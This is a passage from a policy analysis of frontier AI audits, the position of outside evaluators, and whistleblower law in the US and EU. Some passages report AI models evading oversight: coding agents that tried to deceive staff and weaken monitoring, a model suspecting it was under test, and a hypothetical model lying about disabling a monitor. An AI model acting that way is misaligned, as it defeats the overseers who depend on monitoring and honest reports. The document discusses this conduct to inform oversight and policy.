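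The White House accord covers more companies but is less detailed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, published on September 29. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The internal team resembles Schuett's internal audit function, but the commitment that creates it doesn't require it to be independent of management.

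*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. They will hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. The criticism is sound, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might profit from stricter requirements. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and get a favorable report. Section 10A sets stricter rules for financial audits. An accounting firm can't design a client's financial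 information systems or run its internal audits while auditing it. The firm must replace the lead partner on the audit after five years. The client's audit committee, not management, hires and pays the firm and settles its disputes with management over financial reporting.

### What Illinois will require

Of these audits, only the one in Illinois is required by law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the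 audit's result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, made the required disclosures and avoided materially false statements about its safety practices. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it may make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

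The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. An auditor who finds that the developer skipped a required test therefore depends on the developer to pass that on. If the summary hides the finding, the developer may be breaking the Act's rule against false statements, but the Act gives the auditor no special way to tell anyone. Members of the public, presumably including auditors, will be able to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most such incidents involve actual harm, so a skipped test would not qualify. The Act also doesn't release the auditor from the developer's confidentiality terms.

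The report may also come too late. Suppose the auditor discovers in March that the company plans to release a model in April without the safeguards its framework requires. The Act doesn't require the auditor to warn the board or the state before finishing the report, and it sets no deadline for finishing.

Illinois could fix this by copying Section 10A. An auditor who found a serious breach would tell the board, and if the company didn't notify the attorney general within a business day, the auditor would. Companies may show less to someone who might report them, which is a serious problem for voluntary evaluations but less of one here, because the law already entitles the auditor to the materials. A stronger objection is that "serious breach" is harder to define for AI safety than for accounts, so auditors might report every doubtful case to the state to protect themselves. The duty could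 start with clear breaches, such as a required test that nobody ran or a result that the company misreported.

### The evaluator's dilemma

A contracted evaluator usually has no legal right to access the model and no duty to report. The developer decides whether to provide the model, how long to provide it, and whether to include the version without safeguards. In return, the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. If the results are alarming and the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator can break the agreement or stay quiet while the public assumes outside testing went well.

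The law gives evaluators little help. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, either for reporting a danger or for helping a government investigation. The Act's protections also exclude contractors, whom developers often use for safety testing. If a developer punishes an evaluator by not inviting it to test the next model, the evaluator probably has no claim under the Act, and the developer can easily give another reason for its decision.

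Evaluators may think it wiser to protect their access to a developer's models than to publish a critical report. Suppose an evaluator expects to test six more models, with a 5% chance each time of finding a serious problem that the developer then fixes. Keeping access would lead to 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 expected fixes. If publishing has a 50% chance of ending that access, it reduces the expected fixes by 0.15. On these invented numbers, publishing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 15% chance of getting an equally serious problem fixed.

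But the same reasoning will apply to every later model as long as the evaluator expects more work, so an evaluator who always follows it may never publish anything critical. The reasoning also assumes that the developer will fix problems reported privately. If the developer has just ignored one, the 5% estimate is probably too high. Developers can also choose among evaluators, so those who never object publicly may get more of the work, which would make outside testing look more reassuring than it should.

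### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before signing the contract, especially if the developer has promised the government or its own board an outside assessment. Anthropic's terms for external reviewers are a good starting point. The evaluator should ask for the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, to disclose how much access it had and who paid, to correct the developer publicly if it misdescribes the results, and to take urgent findings directly to the board's safety committee. A developer can reasonably insist on checking a draft for trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but the contract should limit the check to those and set a deadline.

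If the developer won't agree to this, the evaluator can still disclose the restrictions. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report. Such a note lets readers decide how much to trust the report, though it doesn't reveal what the evaluator would otherwise have written. Allowing it is a small concession, so the evaluator has good reason to turn down the job if the developer refuses.

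When the evidence supports only part of the developer's claim, the evaluator can issue something like a financial auditor's *qualified opinion*, which endorses a statement except for a named problem. For example, an evaluator might report that the model completed none of the cyberattacks in the test, but that the developer didn't provide the version without safeguards that its staff use. The exception should be in the first sentence of the summary, because the developer may quote only that sentence.

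An evaluator who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model said so often that it suspected a test that Apollo thought its results would reveal little about how the model behaved elsewhere. Apollo had too little time to develop better tests, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic reported this when it released the model. Apollo's refusal didn't stop the release, but it gave readers more accurate information than a list of passed tests would have.

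Refusing to sign will have more force in Illinois, where the lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. A developer that fails to get the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. But it could still switch to a more agreeable firm without explaining why, because the Illinois act has no rule like the one for listed companies. When a listed company changes its financial auditor, it must disclose recent disagreements with the old one, who must state publicly whether the company's account is accurate.

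It makes sense for an evaluator to withdraw when the developer keeps narrowing the tests or misusing the results, because the evaluator's name lends credibility to claims the evaluator doesn't believe. But the developer may keep mentioning the evaluator's earlier involvement, and leaving silently doesn't correct that. If the contract permits only one sentence, the evaluator can state that it ended its work before completing an assessment and that nobody should treat its involvement as an endorsement. Under the Illinois act, large developers will have to publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model, so readers will be able to compare the developer's account with the evaluator's.

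## Reporting to public authorities in the United States

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Employees who get that response may want to take their warning to the government. Whether American law protects them depends on who they are, what they report, who receives the report and how well founded their belief is.

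No single statute covers everyone who works for a private company. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists the federal laws one by one, each with its own protected people and procedures, and the states add more. A report has to meet every condition of at least one law, so meeting half the conditions of two laws gives no protection. These are the main laws that could help an insider at a frontier developer:

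| Law | Who can report | What about | Which authorities | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of law | Any government or law enforcement agency | Reasonable cause |
| California's SB 53 | Covered employees | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general or a federal authority | Reasonable cause |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and many individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, including legislatures | Reasonable belief |
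| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, defined broadly | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Any government or law enforcement agency | Good faith |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies and Congress | Reasonable belief |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who reports to the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Reasonable belief |

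### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry, but only when they report lawbreaking. It suits safety staff better than many state laws because it applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knows about the problem, so a second tester who sends the attorney general the same finding as the first can still be protected.

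SB 53 made this older law much more useful by giving AI developers new legal duties. Any employee, on the safety team or not, can now report a large developer for ignoring its published safety framework, leaving required information out of a transparency report, or failing to tell the state about a serious incident. LawAI notes that employees can also, for the first time, report a company's false statements about its safety framework, as long as they go to the authorities and not the public.

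Section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors, and it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

### The danger test in SB 53

SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly how many people that includes. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

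A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". As FindLaw reproduces the definition, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

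- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a risk from a model that never leaves the company can qualify. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model contributed little to the harm.

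Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold of more than 50 people, so an attack that would kill 40 and seriously injure 11 meets it. The threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, and the chance of that harm only has to be "material". A 2% risk of 1,000 deaths could therefore qualify if a court considers 2% material, even though the expected toll is 20, while a near-certain risk of 40 deaths could not.

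The limit on types of harm may matter more than the numerical threshold. If a criminal gang directs a model to attack hospital computers, the attack has human oversight, so it falls outside the second category however many patients die. LawAI also points out that a model might cause hundreds of deaths across separate incidents without any single incident meeting the threshold.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general or to "a federal authority". The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. SB 53 also doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which collects incident reports from developers. An employee can report a breach of law to OES under section 1102.5, but a report to OES about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law isn't clearly protected.

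A developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a covered employee from making these reports. Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but LawAI criticizes SB 53 for adding no guarantee of anonymity or confidentiality for reports made outside the company.

### New York and Illinois

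New York's section 740 protects people who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. Before going to a public body, the insider must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer. The law waives this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the insider reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence or reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows and won't fix the problem. A tester who learns on Friday of a dangerous release planned for Monday could probably rely on the exception for imminent and serious danger.

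From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section of its own, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law will protect people who report breaches of the act.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025, and it requires only a good-faith belief. This is the most generous standard in the table because it can protect a tester who honestly but unreasonably misreads a result. The Act also treats many contractors as employees, unless they run independent businesses outside the company's control and usual line of work. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds new duties, and employees can report breaches of them.

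Insiders can't simply choose the state with the best protection, because the law that applies usually depends on where they work. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, but a tester in a company's New York office could have quite different protection from a California colleague who finds the same danger, if that danger breaks no law.

### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

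Securities law concerns what a company tells investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, anyone can report a possible violation to the SEC, and can do so anonymously through a lawyer. If the information is original and leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected, whereas SB 53 offers no reward.

Directors, internal auditors and outside accountants who learn of a violation through their duties usually can't collect an SEC award unless an exception applies. One exception covers people who reported the matter inside the company and then waited 120 days. People in these roles can still report to the SEC sooner without seeking an award.

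SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the SEC, applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

The 2024 complaint against OpenAI relied on this rule. In a letter to the SEC's chair, which the Washington Post published that July, the whistleblowers objected to the consent requirement. They also alleged that OpenAI's agreements banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards.

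The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over all its agreements containing confidentiality terms, tell past and present staff about their right to report, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

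The complaint was well designed. The wording of an agreement can be enough to break the rule, so the complainants didn't have to prove that any model was dangerous or that the agreements had silenced anyone. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not help a researcher who wants to warn another agency about a lawful release. Complainants may also wait years for news, since the SEC generally doesn't confirm or deny that it is investigating.

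The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

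A listed developer also makes more statements that could turn out to be fraudulent. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a warning, an insider would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid the general danger from investors, but could still argue that it left out a specific problem. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because its reports described privacy failures as a possibility when it allegedly knew that one had already happened. A developer that describes losing control of a model as a future possibility could face the same argument if that has already happened.

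### A false claim that a model passed a test

Suppose a large developer in California announces that its new model passed the bioweapons test its safety framework requires, but an engineer knows that nobody ran the test.

The engineer has strong protection. Skipping the test breaches the framework, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about complying with it. Under section 1102.5, any employee can report either breach to OES, the attorney general or another agency. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the company may have a defense if whoever wrote the announcement had been misinformed. The engineer is protected even if that defense succeeds, because reasonable cause to believe there was a breach is enough.

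If the developer is publicly traded and the claim was important to investors, the engineer can also report it to the SEC and may receive an award. Another option is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing.

The protection is weaker in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, in which a company misdescribes a test showing that its model will carry out cyberattacks for anyone who jailbreaks it. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risks and about compliance with the company's framework. A human-directed attack that does tens of millions of dollars of damage is not a catastrophic risk, so a false statement about it may be outside the ban unless the company also misstated its compliance. The researcher might still argue that the statement deceived customers in breach of consumer protection law.

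None of these California provisions protects the engineer for giving the same evidence to a journalist. It is doubtful that California law protects a private tip to a member of Congress, but Sarbanes-Oxley would protect it if the engineer reasonably believed the developer was defrauding its shareholders.

### A lawful danger to 40 people

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model gives useful help to someone planning a poisoning, and estimates that the worst plausible attack would kill or seriously injure 40 people. The company has followed its framework and told no lies, and it releases the model anyway.

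In California the researcher has no clear protection for telling the authorities, because Section 1102.5 requires a suspected breach of law and SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people. A covered employee who reasonably believed that 60 people were at risk would keep SB 53's protection even if the true figure was 40. But the law depends on honest estimates, and the threshold gives staff a reason to exaggerate them.

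New York would protect the same report if the researcher first tried to notify the employer or had a valid reason not to. Illinois would protect it if it was based on a good-faith belief. In both states the researcher needs to describe the danger specifically, for example by identifying the poison, the help the model gives and what an attacker could not have found elsewhere.

Federal contracting law might also protect insiders. Gitau and colleagues point to section 4712 of the federal procurement code, which protects employees of federal contractors and grantees when they tell a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar law covers Defense Department contractors. Several frontier developers have sold models to the government, and section 4712 doesn't clearly require the danger to arise from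 the federal contract. A lawyer could argue that it covers the poisoning risk, but an insider should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

### A contractor who finds a model deceiving its developer

The last example resembles a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, in which agents doing internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Suppose a contractor in California finds similar behavior in a developer's logs, and managers decide not to tell the state.

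SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth, which doesn't, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is excluded. For example, if a model lied about switching off a monitor while a contractor was testing its programming skill, that could be a critical safety incident, but it would not be one if the contractor was testing whether the model would tell that lie.

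A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer discovers the deception on December 1 and there is no imminent risk, it has until December 16 to report. An employee who goes to OES on December 5 is therefore reporting an incident but not yet a breach of the reporting duty. After December 16, an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company filed nothing has a much stronger claim. A covered employee could go to the attorney general earlier if the behavior also revealed a specific and substantial danger.

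The contractor has neither option, since both California laws protect only employees. LawAI suggests that someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Many testers are employees of a separate firm, and they are a little better protected. Section 1102.5 can stop the testing firm from firing them for reporting a client's lawbreaking, though it can't stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm.

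In New York, an individual contractor working for the developer's business can use section 740 unless the contractor is also an employer. Once the RAISE Act is in force, the developer will have 72 hours to report the incident, so failing to report it will become a breach much sooner than in California.

Federal criminal law also protects contractors by making it a crime to harm anyone's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. This would matter if the agent had also broken into another company's systems and someone at the developer might be criminally responsible. But prosecutors, not the contractor, decide whether to bring a case.

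### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a national standard for which reports by AI insiders are protected. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report to the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They would need a reasonable belief that they were reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let somebody steal advanced AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

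The bill would help most in the poisoning example, where California law offers no protection. It would also protect the individual contractor if the deception amounted to a specific danger. It would add less in the case of the false test claim, because it covers breaches of federal law and the clearest breach in that case is of SB 53, a state law. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws. They also want it to cover researchers at independent evaluation organizations, who may have no employment or contractor relationship with the developer whose model they test.

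Their most important criticism is of the words "failure to appropriately respond". No comparable federal whistleblower law has this requirement. The insider would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate.

The requirement has some merit because it discourages people from reporting a danger that the company has already fixed. New York's notice rule does much the same thing better, because an insider can prove that they told the employer but may not be able to find out everything the employer did next.

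Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the defense bill. Because Congress passes a defense bill every year, Tech Policy Press considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The House version of the bill had its own proposal on AI reporting. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a legal alert, describes a subcommittee's plan to track AI incidents within the Defense Department, with provisions for protected disclosures. That program would cover the department's AI, not developers' conduct in general.

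Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Its whistleblower section would protect employees and independent contractors. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the section covers violations of federal law and regulations, so it would not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The draft would also suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. That could include SB 53, and California's covered employees would then lose their current protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law, though general laws such as section 1102.5 would remain in place.

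In July the sponsors turned the core of this draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but left out the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

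In early December 2026, none of these protections was law, so insiders could not yet rely on them. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no progress on the Senate bill after its introduction on May 15, 2025, and by August 2026 its supporters were looking to the defense bill instead. Congress was still fighting over the defense bill at the start of December, and an amendment that has been filed may not make it into the final text. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, expires when the new Congress convenes, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

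### How serious a danger should insiders be able to report?

Some people want the law to protect insiders who report any substantial and specific danger, while others would limit protection to reports of lawbreaking or, as in SB 53, catastrophic dangers.

The argument for a wide standard is that an insider often can't tell how large a danger is. Finding out may take an investigation, which begins with a report. LawAI worries that SB 53's threshold will deter people from reporting because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk would harm more than 50 people. It also considers that threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law.

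Federal employees already have this wider protection. It covered Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were leaving too few officers on patrol to keep the public safe. The appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and in 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered her reinstatement. Her warning was protected even though it concerned traffic accidents and crime in parks, which are far less serious than the harms in SB 53.

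Those factors would exclude a general fear about where the AI race is heading but could cover a finding, two weeks before release, that a particular safeguard fails in 30 of 100 attempts.

The best argument for a narrow standard is that almost every capable model poses some danger. A model that helps chemists will occasionally help someone make a poison, and a company may reasonably decide that the benefits are greater. If every employee who disagrees can report the decision to an agency, officials may receive so many reports about disputed trade-offs that they miss the urgent ones. A fixed numerical threshold also gives employers more certainty than a standard that requires a jury to decide whether a belief about an unfamiliar technology was reasonable. LawAI acknowledges that SB 53's limit to covered employees has a related advantage, because the people best placed to assess these risks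 will probably write better-informed reports.

People who care about innovation do not appear to generally oppose these laws. LawAI notes that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball reacted favorably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53. Obernolte, who sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has led efforts in Congress to block state AI laws.

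The wide standard is better for confidential reports to an authority. An official can dismiss a weak report without stopping a release or publishing a secret, but people may die if nobody dares to send a good one. A high threshold makes more sense for deciding when the government can act. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same limits of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Requiring that much is defensible before the government shuts down a company's main product, but much harder to defend before a tester can safely tell an official what happened in a test.

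### What the authorities can do with a report

California's attorney general can demand documents and can sue a developer that breaches SB 53. If an insider's report describes a danger but no breach, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. The attorney general could ask the company questions but might have no legal means of stopping a model's release. An insider with evidence of both a breach and a danger should therefore describe the breach first, even if the danger worries them more.

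The attorney general has more influence over OpenAI than over other developers because of the 2025 agreement about its nonprofit. An insider who believes OpenAI is keeping safety information from the nonprofit's directors could reasonably mention that agreement in a report.

OES can collect incident reports and notice patterns in them, but it has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. LawAI also thinks both offices need more specialized expertise. In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These may help officials find experts, though the state will still have to pay them and get them access to the model. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports each year, which should give the first official indication of whether anyone uses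 this route.

In Washington, the agencies with expertise in AI tend not to be the ones with power over companies. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, knows how to test models. In October it joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The SEC and FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence, but they handle cases of misled investors and consumers. LawAI wrote in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks as such.

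The FTC is currently the most promising federal agency to send evidence of false safety claims to. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on recent security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An insider who knows that a company's answers are incomplete can tell investigators which document to ask for. This is likely to get a quicker response than taking a new concern to an agency that has never looked at the company. California's section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of the law.

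Two proposals would give the Commerce Department a way to restrict AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict even internal use of a model, with provisional orders lasting up to 45 days and final ones up to 90. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the officials who receive incident reports would have no subpoena power, so they would depend on whatever the developer or an insider sent them. Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in October, would require the department to go to federal court to block a model. The bill would also override SB 53, though Anthropic has since said it will revise that part.

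Congress can't order a company to stop a release without passing a law, but its committees can subpoena documents, question executives under oath and publish what they find. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that month showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. A committee can also publish an insider's evidence, so insiders should agree on confidentiality before handing anything over.

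Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, and AI companies are among the targets. It isn't yet clear who will lead the inquiries. The incoming speaker has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

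An insider in California is better off approaching a committee that has already opened an inquiry than tipping off a sympathetic member, because section 1102.5 expressly covers information given to a public body that is investigating. Committees need time to issue subpoenas and arrange hearings, so an insider worried about a release next week should also contact an agency.

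## Reporting to public authorities in the European Union and Britain

The Californian contractor who finds a model deceiving its developer would have a much better chance of protection in the European Union, where the law covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. Britain protects fewer kinds of people than the EU, but it protects them even when they report a danger that breaks no law. Britain's main gap is that it has no obvious public authority to receive a warning about a frontier model.

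### Who the EU Directive protects

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards that every member state had to write into its own law. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors (including non-executives), volunteers, trainees, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment.

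The protection extends to people who confidentially help with a report at work, to colleagues and relatives who could suffer for it in their own jobs, and to companies that the person reporting owns or works for. So if a tester at a small evaluation firm reports a developer and the developer cancels the firm's contract, the cancellation can count as retaliation. It is less clear whether the firm could complain about not getting the next contract, though the Directive lists loss of business as a form of harm. Once people show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and whoever caused the harm has to justify it.

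To qualify for protection, people need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that the Directive covered it. They don't violate a confidentiality agreement, even by revealing trade secrets, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. Neither an employment contract nor a private arbitration clause can waive these rights. But separate rules still govern classified information and lawyers' professional secrets.

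### Choosing a channel and waiting for an answer

Under the Directive, insiders can report inside the company first or go straight to an authority, though member states must encourage internal reporting where it would work and the insider sees no risk of retaliation.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. A company or authority that receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it, then up to three months to tell the insider what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority can take up to six months in justified cases. An authority that lacks the power to deal with the problem must pass the report to one that has that power, and tell the insider.

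These deadlines are too slow for many model releases. If a tester files an internal report on October 13 about a model due for release on November 24, and the company acknowledges it on October 20, the company could wait until January 20 to give feedback, eight weeks after the release. Under SB 53, a covered employee in California would at least get monthly updates in the meantime.

The Directive also protects some people who go public, which American law rarely does for private-sector staff. They must meet one of these conditions:

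- they reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

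The tester can't use the first condition before the release, and an internal report alone would never satisfy it. The second is more promising, particularly if the company plans to let people download the model, because it can't undo that. But the danger has to come from a *breach*, so the tester still needs to identify the rule that was or would be broken.

### What changed in August 2026

Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* supplies many of those rules by applying the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission warned that protection from retaliation would not automatically apply to such reports until August 2, 2026.

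On the same date that insiders gained legal protection, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which lets it act on their reports. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

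The AI Office takes these reports through an online tool. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether the matter is within its powers. Feedback can take three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the tester used the tool on October 13, the office should say by early November, about three weeks before the release, whether it can handle the case.

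CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool that anyone can use. The whistleblower tool is the better choice for an insider because it is designed for people inside or close to a provider. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

The Directive defines its scope partly through a list of EU laws, and the version in force at the end of 2024 did not include the AI Act. A member state that copied the list into its own statute may not have updated it, so an employer could argue that national law doesn't cover a report of an AI Act violation. The insider could answer that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so its Article 87 needs no national statute. That is a good argument, but an insider who relies on it may be the first to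 test it in court.

### When a danger breaks no EU rule

The Directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of a rule, but it defines a breach broadly. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of a rule. For example, a developer might defeat the purpose of a required test by running it on a weakened version of its model and claiming that it had complied. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal a breach.

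The AI Act also makes it a breach to leave some dangers unaddressed. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a researcher could report a developer for failing to reduce the risk of 40 people being poisoned, which SB 53 excludes. The developer might reply that "systemic risk" means harm that can spread on a large scale.

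Models that stay inside the company are the biggest gap. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a developer's code might be essential to its products, but a model that only runs safety experiments probably isn't. An insider concerned about internal use should explain how that use affects a product on sale in the EU.

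### What Britain protects

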